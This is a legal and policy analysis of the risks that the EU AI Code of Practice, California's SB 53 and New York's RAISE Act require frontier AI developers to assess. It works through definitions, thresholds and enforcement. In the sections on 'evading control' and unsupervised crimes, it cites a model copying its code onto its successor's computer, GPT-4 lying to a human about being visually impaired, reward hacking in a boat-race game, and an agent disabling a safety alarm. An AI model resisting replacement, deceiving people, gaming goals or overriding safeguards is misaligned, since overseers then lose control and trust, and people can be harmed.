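# Which AI harms must be assessed: listed risks and severity thresholds in the EU Code of Practice, California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act

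## The three texts and what it means for a harm to have an assessor

Rules now specify which large-scale harms the developers of the most capable AI models must examine. In Europe and the United States, these rules are mainly in three texts: the Safety and Security chapter of the EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, California's Senate Bill 53 (SB 53), and New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education Act (the RAISE Act). A harm covered by one text may have no assessor under another, meaning that the other text gives no developer, outside evaluator or public authority the job of examining it.

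If a chatbot misled millions of voters into backing one candidate, the Code would class this as harmful manipulation. That is one of the four "specified" risks that CSET (2025), a research centre at Georgetown University, lists as compulsory for providers to assess. The other three are loss of control, cyber offence and CBRN (chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear) threats. Neither state law covers the case, because both apply only to "catastrophic risk", which requires a minimum amount of death, injury or property damage as well as one of three kinds of model conduct. Swinging an election causes no such damage. A Californian developer may study the problem anyway, especially if it also sells in Europe, but SB 53 gives state officials no grounds to demand the study.

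### Who wrote the texts and whom they cover

The European Commission appointed independent experts as chairs and vice-chairs to lead the drafting of the Code's safety chapter, which took nine months and several rounds of comment from providers and civil society. Their introductory statement in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* presents the chapter as one way to comply with the part of the AI Act, the EU's 2024 regulation on artificial intelligence, that covers general-purpose models with systemic risk. Systemic risk is risk that is specific to the most capable models, has a significant impact on the EU market and can spread at scale. The Commission published the Code on 10 July 2025. The duties behind it took effect on 2 August 2025, with a year's grace before enforcement, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025).

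SB 53 is an ordinary statute, enacted on 29 September 2025 and in force since 1 January 2026. In its findings, the legislature credits a state working group on frontier models with the principles behind the law. AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025) reproduces these findings with the full text.

Governor Kathy Hochul signed a first version of the RAISE Act in December 2025 on the understanding that lawmakers would amend it, and she signed the amendments on 27 March 2026. The law firm Cooley's comparison, *New York's Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026), shows that the amendments replaced New York's definition of catastrophic risk and its test of which developers the law covers with California's. The amended act takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to the text of the bill, the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026). Chip Dispatch's *New York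 Opens AI Safety Registration Portal* (2026) instead described the law as taking effect when the state opened registration on 10 November.

| | EU Code, safety chapter | SB 53 | RAISE Act, as amended |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute | 10^25 operations (a presumption) | More than 10^26 (a definition) | More than 10^26 (a definition) |
| Revenue test for full duties | None | Above $500 million | Above $500 million |
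| Enforcer | The Commission's AI Office | Attorney general | Attorney general, with a new office in the Department of Financial Services |
| Largest fine | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, for breach of the AI Act | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |

The compute threshold in the state laws is ten times the EU's, so a model trained with 5 × 10^25 operations falls under the EU presumption but neither state law, however dangerous it turns out to be. A provider can contest the EU presumption, whereas the state threshold is part of the definition of "frontier model". Compute spent on later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning counts toward the state threshold. The Code's chairs said they had drafted for about 5 to 15 providers. They also warned that hundreds of models might pass 10^25 within a few years and urged the Commission to update the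 EU threshold.

The state laws have a second gap, which depends on revenue. A developer with a 10^26 model and $400 million in revenue, including its affiliates' revenue, has to report serious incidents, avoid false statements about catastrophic risk, and publish basic facts about each new model, such as its release date, languages and intended uses. It does not have to write a frontier AI framework, the public document in which a large frontier developer (one above the revenue threshold) sets out how it assesses and manages catastrophic risk. So for the smaller company, neither state law requires anyone to assess even the harms that the definition covers.

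The texts also differ in what an assessment leads to. Signatories of the Code's safety chapter commit to go ahead with a model only if they find its systemic risks acceptable, and they justify that finding to the AI Office in a Model Report. The first version of New York's act would have barred developers from deploying a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. The amendments removed that prohibition, and Cooley describes both state laws as centred on transparency and reporting.

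### What signing the Code changes

The Code is a voluntary way to comply with Article 55 of the AI Act, which is binding. Article 55(1) requires every provider of a model with systemic risk to evaluate the model, assess and mitigate possible systemic risks, track and report serious incidents, and secure the model and its infrastructure. Under Article 55(2), a provider may rely on a code of practice to demonstrate compliance until the EU publishes a harmonised standard. A provider that follows neither a code nor a standard must show the Commission "alternative adequate means" of compliance. Under Article 56, the AI Office encourages and facilitates the drafting of codes, and the Office and the AI Board, a body of member-state representatives, assess whether they are adequate. The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* reports that the Commission and the Board have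 confirmed that this Code is adequate.

A signatory that follows the Code therefore has an accepted way to demonstrate compliance. The Commission also promises signatories a lighter administrative burden and more legal certainty. Bertuzzi (2025), in *AI developers see EU code of practice confirmed, initial signatories released*, reported that signatories were also expected to face less scrutiny and smaller fines. Article 55(2) reserves the "presumption of conformity" for harmonised standards, so CSET overstates the Code's effect when it writes that the Code offers one. The AI Office can still conclude that a signatory has fallen short of Article 55.

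Kroet (2025) counted about 26 companies among the first to sign the Code. The Commission's list in September 2026 had 21 names, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. xAI has signed only the safety chapter, but that is the relevant chapter here, so this report treats xAI like the other signatories. Many of the smaller signatories probably have no model with systemic risk, in which case they have no obligations under the chapter.

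Meta declined to sign the Code, so the Code's list of four risks does not bind it. Its duty to assess systemic risk comes directly from Article 55(1), and it has to satisfy the Commission that its own method is adequate. Every signatory with a covered model must assess harmful manipulation because the Code names it, while Meta would have to identify it as a systemic risk under the general duty. The difference may be small in practice. CSET expects the Code to indicate the depth and rigour that regulators will want from providers who choose another way to comply.

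### Enforcement and the federal challenge, as of December 2026

The grace period ended on 2 August 2026. According to *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (Gao, 2026), the AI Office can now demand documents (Article 91), evaluate models and require access to them (Article 92), order corrective measures (Article 93) and impose fines (Article 101). *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026) adds that the Commission can restrict a model's availability. The Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August. *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* (Mätzler) reports that providers of models with systemic risk received extra questions about Article 55, and that the Office now expects every provider to have signed the Code or be complying in some other way.

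The Office has few staff for the powers it holds. Stan (2026) put the unit that evaluates models at 36 people in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*. The Code's chairs had recommended 100 for the Office's safety unit.

The EU's 2026 AI Omnibus package changed the AI Act's timetable, but not for general-purpose models. It postponed the rules for "high-risk" AI systems, a separate category defined by use, such as systems that decide access to education. Those rules now apply from 2 December 2027, or from 2 August 2028 for systems built into regulated products (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, *Regulating AI Agents*, 2026).

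In the United States, it is uncertain whether the federal government will displace the state laws, though it has not done so yet. An executive order of December 2025 led the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, on grounds that include interference with interstate commerce and conflict with existing federal rules. JD Supra's *Navigating the Emerging Federal-State AI Showdown* stresses that the order itself displaces nothing, and state laws stay in effect unless a challenge succeeds. Manatt's *The Coming AI Preemption War* names SB 53 as a possible target, on the First Amendment theory that such laws compel speech, but considers the administration's theories fragile or untested in this setting. In April 2026 the department joined xAI's challenge to a different kind of AI law, in Colorado. Axios' *Justice Department joins xAI challenge to Colorado AI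 law* (2026) quotes officials objecting to diversity requirements, which have no counterpart in SB 53 or the RAISE Act.

Congress is the more serious threat to both state laws. In June 2026 Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan released a draft that would preempt state laws for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). Law360's *Draft House Bill Aims To Set Federal AI Regulatory Standard* quotes the draft as barring laws "targeting the development of AI models", which seems to describe both state laws. The draft would also require large developers to address and disclose "catastrophic" risks, so a federal definition would determine which harms count. A Senate draft would also override state laws, while creating a duty of care for AI companies, according to Stan (2026) in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block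 unsafe models*. Neither draft has become law. New York is preparing to enforce its act, and its attorney general announced a dedicated unit on 17 November, according to EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026).

### Four outcomes for a harm

A harm pathway is a sequence of events by which a model's behaviour or use leads to a harm. Starting from a pathway makes it easier to check whether the harm has an assessor. Under each text, a pathway has one of four outcomes.

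1. The text names the harm, and the developer must assess it. A model that gives expert help with a nerve agent capable of killing thousands is an example under all three.
2. The text does not name the harm, but the developer must look for risks of its kind. Measure 2.1 of the Code contains such an open identification duty: besides the four specified risks, signatories compile and analyse a list of others that could be systemic. The state laws have no equivalent.
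3. Nobody has to examine the harm in advance, but the developer must report it once it has happened.
4. Nobody is responsible for it, before or after. Voter manipulation is in this position in California and New York.

The third outcome, a duty to report a harm but not to assess it beforehand, is easy to mistake for coverage. Suppose a model escapes its developer's control and one person dies. The states define catastrophic risk as involving more than fifty deaths or serious injuries, so no one had to assess the chance of this death. The event is still a "critical safety incident", which the developer must report within 15 days in California and 72 hours in New York. The Code sets its own deadlines for serious incidents, including ten days for a death, counted from when the signatory learns that its model was involved. These reports may lead a developer to assess the pathway next time, but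 only after someone has died.

In the fourth outcome, "nobody" means nobody under the text in question. General law still applies, and the RAISE Act expressly adds its duties to those under other law. On 16 November 2026, California's attorney general relied on general law to sue OpenAI over a July intrusion by about 700 autonomous agents into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026) describes claims of unfair competition and public nuisance. Such a suit can penalise carelessness and may deter some of it, but it does not make anyone responsible for examining a particular pathway to harm before the damage occurs.

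### Harms that fall between expert teams

The four outcomes describe legal responsibility. A harm can legally have an assessor even if no one actually examines it. This can happen without negligence, because developers divide the work by speciality.

Imagine a developer with one team for cyber offence and another for manipulation. The pathway runs as follows: a model talks an employee of a water utility into giving up a password, then uses it to tamper with the treatment controls. The cyber team has tested whether the model can break into such networks from outside, and it succeeds 1% of the time. The manipulation team has tested whether the model can shift the opinions of large groups, and found a small effect. Both findings are correct. The risk, however, is

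P(harm) = P(model obtains the password) × P(model does damage, given the password).

Neither team has measured either factor. If the first is 0.3 and the second 0.5, the pathway succeeds 15% of the time, fifteen times the rate the cyber team found. These two values are invented, but neither team's results rule them out. The missing test is neither team's job, so more care within the teams would not help, and someone has to be responsible for the pathway as a whole.

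The Code partly addresses this. Measure 8.1 has signatories allocate four responsibilities for systemic risk: oversight, ownership, support and monitoring, and assurance. An executive who does not also run research or product development takes on the monitoring, including risk assessments. Measure 4.1 gives that executive a reason to look across teams, because signatories must judge the "overall systemic risk" as well as each identified risk. But ownership passes down to managers of particular research domains or products, and the gap can reappear at that level. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) concentrates on Measure 8.1 because it needs clarification more than any other measure in that part of the Code. The state laws require less. A large frontier developer must describe the internal governance practices that ensure it carries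 out its own framework, but it decides how to divide the work.

The same gap can arise between companies. Gardhouse and colleagues describe a "many-hands problem" in which one firm provides the model, another builds an agent on it, and a third deploys the agent. This fragments responsibility, and they argue that rules that depend on the provider's disclosures do not fix it. Regulators cannot be relied on to notice what the companies miss. When the Code's chairs finished their work in July 2025, they warned that at the AI Office "it is nobody's job" to scan the frontier of AI development and think about what it means for the Office, and they recommended a technical foresight unit to do this.

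## How to read the definition of catastrophic risk in California and New York

Under both state laws, a harm has an assessor only if it fits the definition of "catastrophic risk". The definition is one long sentence followed by a short list of exclusions, and it is easiest to apply as a set of tests:

Catastrophic risk = F and M and (I or P) and S and (W or A or E) and not X

| Symbol | Test | A case that fails it |
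|---|---|---|
| F | The risk is foreseeable and material | A harm that no careful developer could have anticipated |
| M | The developer's work with the model materially contributes to the harm | Attackers asked the model only for a weather forecast |
| I | More than 50 people die or suffer serious injury | Exactly 50 people die |
| P | Property worth more than $1 billion suffers damage or loss | A fire destroys $900 million of buildings |
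| S | The harm arises from a single incident | Sixty unconnected deaths over a year |
| W | The model gives expert-level help in creating or releasing a CBRN weapon | Expert help with a conventional bomb |
| A | Without meaningful human oversight, the model carries out a cyberattack, or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it | A hacker directs the model at every step |
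| E | The model evades the control of its developer or user | The model does what both of them want |
| X | An exclusion applies | (The risk stays in if none applies) |

Suppose a hospital chain relies on a model for drug doses, an update makes the doses wrong, and 200 patients die. The death toll is far above the minimum, but the model did not help with a weapon (W), did nothing resembling a listed crime (A) and, on the ordinary meaning of the words, did not evade anyone's control (E). Neither state law therefore required anyone to assess this pathway.

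The formula works for both states because New York copied California's wording. The codified definitions differ only in numbering, punctuation, a linking "or" and how they write numbers. Counsel Stack reproduces California's definition, and the New York State Senate's *Section 1420* (2026) contains New York's. Gluck (2026), in *Comparison of California’s SB 53 and New York’s RAISE Act*, also describes them as identical. New York's act covers slightly fewer cases because it applies only to models developed, deployed or operated at least partly in the state, and it exempts academic research at the state's accredited universities.

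The whistleblower section of California's SB 53 contains a second version of the definition. It refers to "foundation models" instead of "frontier models", which removes the compute threshold. Safety staff at a frontier developer are therefore protected if they report a catastrophic risk from one of its smaller models, although the full text in AGORA contains no duty to assess that risk.

The phrase "arising from a single incident", which introduces the three kinds of conduct, comes straight after the words about property damage, so a reader could apply it to property damage alone. More than 50 foreseeable deaths would then be enough, whatever the model had done. The legislative record supports applying the phrase to both kinds of harm. In its bill analysis, *SB 53* (2025), the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection listed both and then wrote that "such harm must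 arise from a single incident" in which the model does one of the three things. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) reads the sentence the same way. New York's lawmakers borrowed the wording after the committee's analysis appeared, and nothing in their bill suggests that they meant something different.

### Likelihood, contribution and severity

Neither statute defines "foreseeable" or "material", or gives a minimum probability. A one-in-a-thousand chance of a mass-casualty attack might be material to one developer and negligible to another. In law, "foreseeable" normally means what a reasonable person in the same position would have anticipated, so a developer should not escape the test by refusing to look for risks. But the word excludes harms that no one in the field has imagined.

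The definition also treats probability and severity separately. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026), which compares AI companies' proposed risk limits, recommends setting limits for misuse by expected harm (probability multiplied by severity). The state definition can give the opposite ranking. A 10% chance of 40 deaths has an expected toll of four, and a 1% chance of 100 deaths has one of one death. Only the second can be a catastrophic risk, because the toll must exceed 50 whatever the probability.

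For test M, the contribution must come from the developer's "development, storage, use, or deployment" of the model. If thieves steal a developer's poorly guarded model weights (the numerical parameters that determine how the model behaves) and use them to make a nerve agent that kills people, the developer's storage of the model may have contributed to the deaths even though it never released the model. "Use" covers models that a company runs only for its own staff. The contribution must be material but need not be the main cause, and a human attacker's decision to misuse the model does not by itself break the causal link. Gluck points out that New York's earlier text had a stricter causation test.

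On the natural reading, deaths and serious injuries count together, so 20 deaths and 31 serious injuries are enough to meet the threshold. The statutes do not define "serious injury", so it is unclear whether severe psychological harm would count.

Property can be tangible or intangible. Stolen money counts and destroyed data probably does, but lost business is more doubtful. If a cyberattack closes a port for two weeks and costs shippers $3 billion in delayed trade, but damages little and steals nothing, it is hard to identify $1 billion of damaged or lost property. The Carnegie Endowment's summary refers to "economic damages", which would cover the shippers' losses, but the statutory wording is narrower. Both laws also exclude any fall in the value of equity, so an attack that destroys $300 million of equipment and cuts the victim's market value by $20 billion counts as $300 million.

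### What counts as one incident

The statutes do not define "incident" either. A pathogen that spreads from one release is presumably a single incident, even if the deaths occur over months in many countries. Fraud is harder to classify. An unsupervised agent might run a scam for six months and take $1,000 from each of two million people, for a total of $2 billion. The pathway passes tests P and S if the whole campaign is one incident, but fails if each theft is a separate incident, because the largest loss is then $1,000, a millionth of the threshold.

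Acts probably belong to one incident if they share a cause and a plan. The incident has to "involve" a model doing one of the listed things, so it can include several acts. SB 53 also tells courts to construe it liberally to achieve its purposes, which New York's bill does not. On this reading, the July 2026 intrusion into Hugging Face would be one incident, even though it involved roughly 700 agents. But the word "single" has to exclude something, and it most clearly excludes harm that builds up from separate interactions. If thousands of users are each harmed in their own conversations with a chatbot, a common flaw in the model may not be enough to make those conversations one incident.

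### Expert-level help with a weapon

Test W is the only one of the three conduct tests aimed squarely at people who misuse a model. It covers help with making or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, however closely a human directs the work. Help with explosives, drones or firearms does not count, even if the attack kills hundreds.

The assistance must also be "expert-level", which Gluck calls a relatively high standard. To explain the idea, the committee contrasted a search engine, which can direct someone to information about dangerous pathogens, with a frontier model, which can combine that information and guide the person through making one. The committee cited a classroom exercise at MIT in which students tested how far chatbots could help people without specialist training. Within an hour, the chatbots had suggested four potential pandemic pathogens and explained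 how to make them from synthetic DNA. This may not have been expert-level help, because an expert would also have to spot mistakes in the laboratory work and solve problems that no published protocol mentions. The statutes do not specify whether a model must be able to do that.

The law would not cover another example the committee used to defend it. In 2022, researchers altered an AI system for designing drugs so that it selected for toxicity instead of against it, and it generated 40,000 potential chemical warfare agents in six hours. A "foundation model" has to be general in its output and adaptable to many tasks, so a system built for one scientific task does not qualify. It therefore cannot be a frontier model, regardless of what it can design.

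### Unsupervised cyberattacks and crimes

Test A requires that the model act with no meaningful human oversight, intervention or supervision, and that its conduct be a cyberattack or one of four crimes: murder, assault, extortion or theft, including theft by false pretense. The oversight condition applies to cyberattacks as well as to the crimes.

This makes the test narrower than the concerns the committee used to justify it. The committee worried that a model could autonomously find weaknesses in networks, and that it could write malware for people who lacked the skill to write their own. Only the autonomous work clearly meets the test. If a criminal uses a model to write malware, checks the model's plan and approves each stage of an attack on a power grid, a human has supervised the conduct. The definition does not limit "human oversight" to oversight by the developer or by someone with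 good intentions. An attacker who supervises the model closely can therefore take an attack out of the definition, even though the damage is the same.

It is unclear how much supervision counts as "meaningful". Someone who gives an agent one instruction and returns a week later has probably not supervised it. Someone who receives hourly summaries and could stop the agent at any time might have, even without reading the summaries. As agents take on longer tasks, more cases will fall between these two.

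The list of crimes is closed, and it omits arson, kidnapping, sabotage and manslaughter. The omission of manslaughter matters because the offender's state of mind usually separates it from murder, and it is unclear what state of mind a model can have.

For crimes such as murder and theft, test A depends on what the model's conduct would have been had a human committed it, so the model needs neither a guilty mind nor a conviction. *Who's guilty when AI helps kill*, an article in the legal newspaper Daily Journal, argues that criminal liability cannot extend to a chatbot because it cannot form a "morally blameworthy desire". If the state definition required a guilty mind in the model, most of test A would never apply under that argument, because no model could commit the equivalent of murder or theft.

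It is harder to decide what the imaginary human was thinking. Suppose a model running a chemical plant disables an alarm to meet its production target, and the resulting leak kills 60 people. A human who did this knowing people would die might be guilty of murder, one who recklessly ignored the danger might be guilty of manslaughter, and one who misunderstood the alarm might have committed no crime. The outward conduct is the same in all three cases, but the list includes murder and not manslaughter.

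Gervais and Nay (2026) argue in *The Phantom Agent* that legal intent has never been simply a record of someone's thoughts, since courts infer it from conduct and circumstances and convict corporations, which have no minds. In two experiments, they examined whether AI agents keep to a goal as successive steps fail and devise negotiating strategies that nobody programmed. They want to attribute an AI system's conduct to the people responsible for it and do not propose a reading of the state definition, but similar evidence could help in applying that definition. If the plant's logs showed that the model predicted the deaths and carried on, the comparison with murder would be much stronger.

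A developer writing a risk assessment has no logs of the event, because it has not happened yet. The safest course is to treat any unsupervised conduct in which a model could knowingly kill someone as falling within the definition. This problem does not arise with cyberattacks, which count whether or not they match a listed crime.

### How far "evading control" reaches

Test E is the shortest, and its scope is the least certain. A model that copied itself to an outside server and resisted attempts to shut it down would clearly meet it. On a very broad reading, any model that fails to do what its user wanted is outside the user's control, so the hospital's faulty dosing system would count after all.

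The committee's examples of loss of control support both a narrow and a broad reading. In one test, a model due for replacement inserted its own code into the computer meant for its successor. In another, GPT-4 tried to hire a person to solve a puzzle designed to keep bots off a website, and told the person that it was visually impaired. Both examples involve getting around a control, which fits the narrow reading. But the committee also described an AI system that learned to score points in a boat-racing game by driving in circles and hitting other boats. This fits the broad reading, because the system pursued the goal its designers had set without escaping any control, but that goal poorly described what they wanted.

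The rest of the statute favours a middle reading of "evading". Both states use the definition of a "critical safety incident" to decide what developers must report. One clause of that definition covers "loss of control" that causes death or injury. Another covers a model that deceives its developer to subvert controls or monitoring, and *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (2026) notes that this clause can apply before any harm occurs. For catastrophic risk, the legislature chose the verb "evading", which suggests getting around a restriction rather than an ordinary malfunction, but does not require deception.

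The words "developer or user" leave unclear whether a model evades its developer's control when a user tricks it into breaking the developer's rules. If it does, nearly every serious misuse would pass test E, including help with a conventional bomb, and the limits in W and A would have little effect. It makes more sense to say that the user, not the model, evaded the developer's control. However, a model that works around its developer's restrictions on its own initiative can meet test E without committing any listed crime.

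### The exclusions

Three exclusions can remove a pathway that passes the other tests. The first covers information that is publicly accessible "in a substantially similar form" from a source other than a foundation model. This reflects the advice of California's working group to focus on marginal risk, the danger that a model adds to what people could already do. The exclusion covers a paragraph copied from a chemistry textbook, but arguably not guidance that draws on thirty papers and adapts the method to the equipment in someone's garage, since no public source offers that guidance in a similar form.

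A developer cannot rely on the exclusion by showing that a rival's chatbot also provides the information, because the other source must not be a foundation model. But if someone posts the chatbot's answer on an ordinary website, the developer may be able to cite the website. The exclusion applies only to risks from information, so it does not cover harmful actions that a model takes itself.

The second exclusion is for lawful activity of the federal government. If the armed forces lawfully use a model in an operation that kills more than 50 people, the risk of those deaths is outside the definition. The exclusion does not cover unlawful federal activity or any activity of state or foreign governments. SB 53 also does not apply where it strictly conflicts with a contract between a federal body and a frontier developer. New York's bill has no such clause.

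The third exclusion covers harm from a model combined with other software if the model did not materially contribute to the harm. It adds little to test M. In practice, it probably reassures developers whose models run inside larger products, where a fault elsewhere in the product may have caused the harm.

The rule on equity, which is in a separate section of each law, changes how to count the billion dollars but does not remove a risk from the definition. If an attack kills 60 people and also causes a stock market crash, the deaths still count.

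### What developers must do about a catastrophic risk

A large frontier developer must write a frontier AI framework, publish it, carry it out and comply with it. The framework has to cover ten subjects, and five of them bear directly on assessment:

- how the developer sets and applies thresholds for capabilities that could pose a catastrophic risk
- how it applies mitigations based on the results
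- how it reviews the assessments and mitigations before deploying a model or using it extensively inside the company
- how it uses third parties
- how it assesses and manages risk from internal use, including the risk that a model circumvents oversight

The other five deal with outside standards, updates to the framework, cybersecurity, incident response and internal governance.

California requires the framework to describe how the developer "approaches" these subjects, while New York requires it to describe "in detail" how the developer "handles" them (Public.Law, *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1421*). Gluck thinks the different verb may make no practical difference. But the words "in detail", which her chart leaves out, give New York's attorney general a better argument against a vague framework.

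When a large developer deploys a new or substantially modified frontier model, it must also publish a transparency report. The report summarises the assessments the developer carried out under its framework, their results, the involvement of outside evaluators and any other steps it took to follow the framework. The developer can redact the report to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, but must explain the redactions as far as those concerns allow and keep the full text for five years.

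Large developers must report separately on internal use because, as the committee put it, the most serious risks may emerge well before deployment. Every three months by default, they send a summary of "any assessment" of catastrophic risk from internal use to California's Office of Emergency Services or to the new office in New York's Department of Financial Services. In California a developer can set another reasonable schedule by notifying the office in writing, while in New York the office has to agree to it. The public does not see these summaries, and both states exempt them from their public records laws.

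None of these duties includes a minimum test. The committee wrote that the bill "does not prescribe any particular standards" for the disclosures and requires developers to explain "whether and how" they assess catastrophic risks. *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (Americans for Responsible Innovation, 2025) argues that nothing in SB 53 prevents a company from announcing that it does essentially nothing about these risks because it thinks them unimportant. It adds that a company that finds a substantial catastrophic risk in a deployed model has no duty to mitigate it.

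That probably goes a little too far. The statutes define a framework as documented protocols "to manage, assess, and mitigate" catastrophic risks, and a page saying that the developer has none would not fit the definition. The attorney general could argue that the developer had failed to publish a compliant document. A developer that promises a particular mitigation must also carry it out while the promise stands. But the group is right about the quality of the work. One developer might hire outside biologists to measure how much its model helps novices in a laboratory, while another gives its model a multiple-choice biology quiz. Both comply if they do what their frameworks describe.

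The penalties may encourage developers to promise less, because a developer with a demanding framework has more ways to break it. A developer can also lower its standards later, so long as it publishes the revised framework and a justification within 30 days. Public criticism and the ban on materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk are checks on this, but neither helps much when a developer openly describes a weak test. Stanford Law School's *California’s “Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act” Gap Analysis* (2026) scored SB 53 against ten principles of AI governance and found only "partial or vague alignment".

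The framework duty also concerns capabilities rather than individual pathways to harm. A developer can therefore comply without examining a pathway that spans two expert teams' specialities, even if that pathway meets every part of the definition.

### Errors in published summaries

Several summaries by specialists get the definition or the duties wrong, and some of the errors would change which harms a developer has to assess. The most serious is in the Future of Privacy Forum's *California’s SB 53*. Its list joins four items with "or": severe harm (50 or more people killed or seriously injured, or at least $1 billion in damage), help with a weapon, unsupervised crime or cyberattack, and evasion of control. In the terms of the formula, it replaces

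(I or P) and (W or A or E)

with

(I or P) or (W or A or E).

Under this version, the 200 hospital deaths would count without any of the three kinds of conduct, and expert help with a chemical weapon would count even if the weapon could injure only five people. Neither meets the enacted definition. Gluck's later chart for the same organisation sets out the structure correctly, although a comment beside it still describes the model behaviours as something the definition "also" includes.

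The law firm Wiley made a different mistake in *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). It reports that evasion of control counts only if it happens "in a manner that demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk". In the New York State Senate's text of the bill, that phrase appears in the clause on deceptive models in the definition of a critical safety incident, and the definition of catastrophic risk has no such qualifier. Moving the phrase there makes the definition circular, because a reader would have to know what a catastrophic risk is before deciding whether an evasion created one. Wiley also leaves extortion off the list of crimes and drops the word "meaningful" before "human oversight". Without that word, even token supervision would take an attack outside test A.

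Other errors are smaller, but someone checking a particular harm or developer could still be misled by them.

| Summary | Its version | The enacted text |
|---|---|---|
| Future of Privacy Forum | 50 or more people, or at least $1 billion | More than 50 people, or more than $1 billion |
| Gluck | Unsupervised conduct that would be "a crime" | Four named crimes, or a cyberattack |
| Gluck | The public transparency report covers assessments of internal use | Those summaries go confidentially to a state office |
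| Future of Privacy Forum, Gluck and Wiley | Every frontier developer summarises its risk assessments | Only large frontier developers do |
| *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* | Companies must mitigate any risk above the death or damage threshold | The risk must also involve one of three kinds of conduct, and developers choose their own mitigations |

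## How the EU Code decides which risks must be assessed

A Californian developer can compare a harm with one definition and stop if it does not fit. A signatory of the Code has to go looking for harms first. Under Measure 2.1, the signatory runs its own search, keeps the risks it judges to be systemic, and then adds four specified systemic risks whatever the search found:

Risks to assess = (risks from the search that pass the filter) + (the four specified risks)

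A signatory can therefore argue that a risk it found in its own search does not belong on the list, but it cannot argue for leaving out any of the four risks the Code specifies.

### Searching for candidates

Providers first list the risks that could come from the model and could be systemic. Appendix 1.1 gives them five types to work from, which together cover nearly all serious harms: risks to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights and society as a whole.

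The appendix, which the Future of Life Institute reproduces with the rest of the chapter, also gives examples that signatories "will draw upon" when they compile the list:

- major accidents, and risks to critical sectors or infrastructure
- risks to public mental health, the environment and non-human welfare
- risks to economic security and democratic processes, and risks from concentration of power
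- risks to freedom of expression and information, non-discrimination, privacy and personal data
- risks from illegal, violent, hateful, radicalising or false content, including child sexual abuse material and intimate images shared without consent

The Code usually uses "will" to state a commitment, so a signatory must consider these examples. The signatory can still leave one off the list if the model could not cause that harm, or could not cause it on a systemic scale.

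When identifying risks, the signatory must take account of general research, using methods such as literature reviews, incident databases, expert interviews and surveys of people the model might affect. It must also consider what it knows about this model and similar ones, including near misses, and any relevant information from the AI Office or the Scientific Panel of Independent Experts.

### Studying the nature and sources of each risk

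Suppose thousands of investment firms run trading agents on the same model. The agents all respond to a piece of bad news by selling at once, and prices collapse. This is a risk to economic security, so it belongs on the list of candidate risks. The signatory then has to analyse what kind of risk it is and where it comes from.

Appendix 1.3 lists 37 possible sources of risk. Fourteen are capabilities, such as operating autonomously or planning over long periods. Ten are propensities, or tendencies to behave in certain ways, such as colluding with other AI systems or failing to coordinate with them. The other 13 concern the model's configuration and surroundings, including its access to tools and the number of people who use it. The trading crash could have sources in all three groups.

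Appendix 1.2 lists six "contributing characteristics" for judging the nature of a risk. A risk looks more systemic if it grows with the model's capabilities, grows with its reach, happens quickly, triggers other failures, is hard to reverse, or lets a few people or events cause disproportionate harm. The market crash would be fast and could spread to other markets, and it becomes more likely as more firms adopt the model. The Code sets no minimum number of these characteristics and gives them no weights, so two signatories could disagree about whether the same risk is systemic.

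The Code's appendix lists hallucination, a model's tendency to produce false information, as a propensity from which a risk might arise, which makes it a source of risk rather than a risk. A signatory therefore has to consider what false output could lead to, such as patients taking the wrong treatment or courts relying on invented evidence, and decide whether that outcome is systemic. *AI, Digital Platforms, and the New Systemic Risk* (Hacker, Edwards and Kasirzadeh, 2025) merges the source with the risk when it says that the Code recognises hallucination as a potential systemic risk.

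### The filter

A candidate stays on the list only if it has three "essential characteristics", which the Code takes from the AI Act:

- It is specific to high-impact capabilities, which are capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced general-purpose models.
- It has a significant impact on the EU market.
- The impact can spread at scale across the value chain, the companies that build on a model and pass it on to users.

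The Act's definition, as given in the Future of Life Institute's *AI Act Documents*, adds that the market impact can be due to the models' reach or to actual or reasonably foreseeable negative effects on the same five interests that Appendix 1.1 lists. Gardhouse and colleagues note that it remains uncertain whether a risk must meet all of the definition's requirements. Their summary treats harm to health or rights as an alternative to an effect on the market, although the words "due to" make such harm a cause of the market effect. The Code is clearer, because it calls its characteristics essential, which implies that a risk must have all of them.

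A serious harm can fail at any of the three points.

A risk must be **specific to high-impact capabilities**, and Hacker and colleagues set out three readings of this requirement. Under the strictest, a category of risk counts only if less advanced models do not pose it at all. That would exclude almost everything, because older models can also help with cyberattacks or disinformation. Under the loosest, a risk counts if it comes from an ability that advanced models have, even one that many other models share, such as writing text. Under the middle reading, a risk counts if its probability and severity, taken together, are significantly higher in the most advanced models.

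Hacker and colleagues would prefer a more open rule but conclude that the comparison of levels is the correct reading. It fits the Act's definition of risk as a combination of probability and severity, and the assumption in the AI Office's guidelines that high-impact capabilities go beyond generic text or image generation. The Code's chairs also wanted a narrow scope and urged the Commission to state that the obligations apply only to risks "specific to the frontier of capabilities".

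This reading lets a provider discard a harm that is severe but no worse than before. Hacker and colleagues cite Chelli and colleagues (2024), who found hallucination rates of 40% for GPT-3.5 and 29% for GPT-4. Both models are now old, but a provider could still point to falling error rates and conclude that harm from false information is not specific to advanced models.

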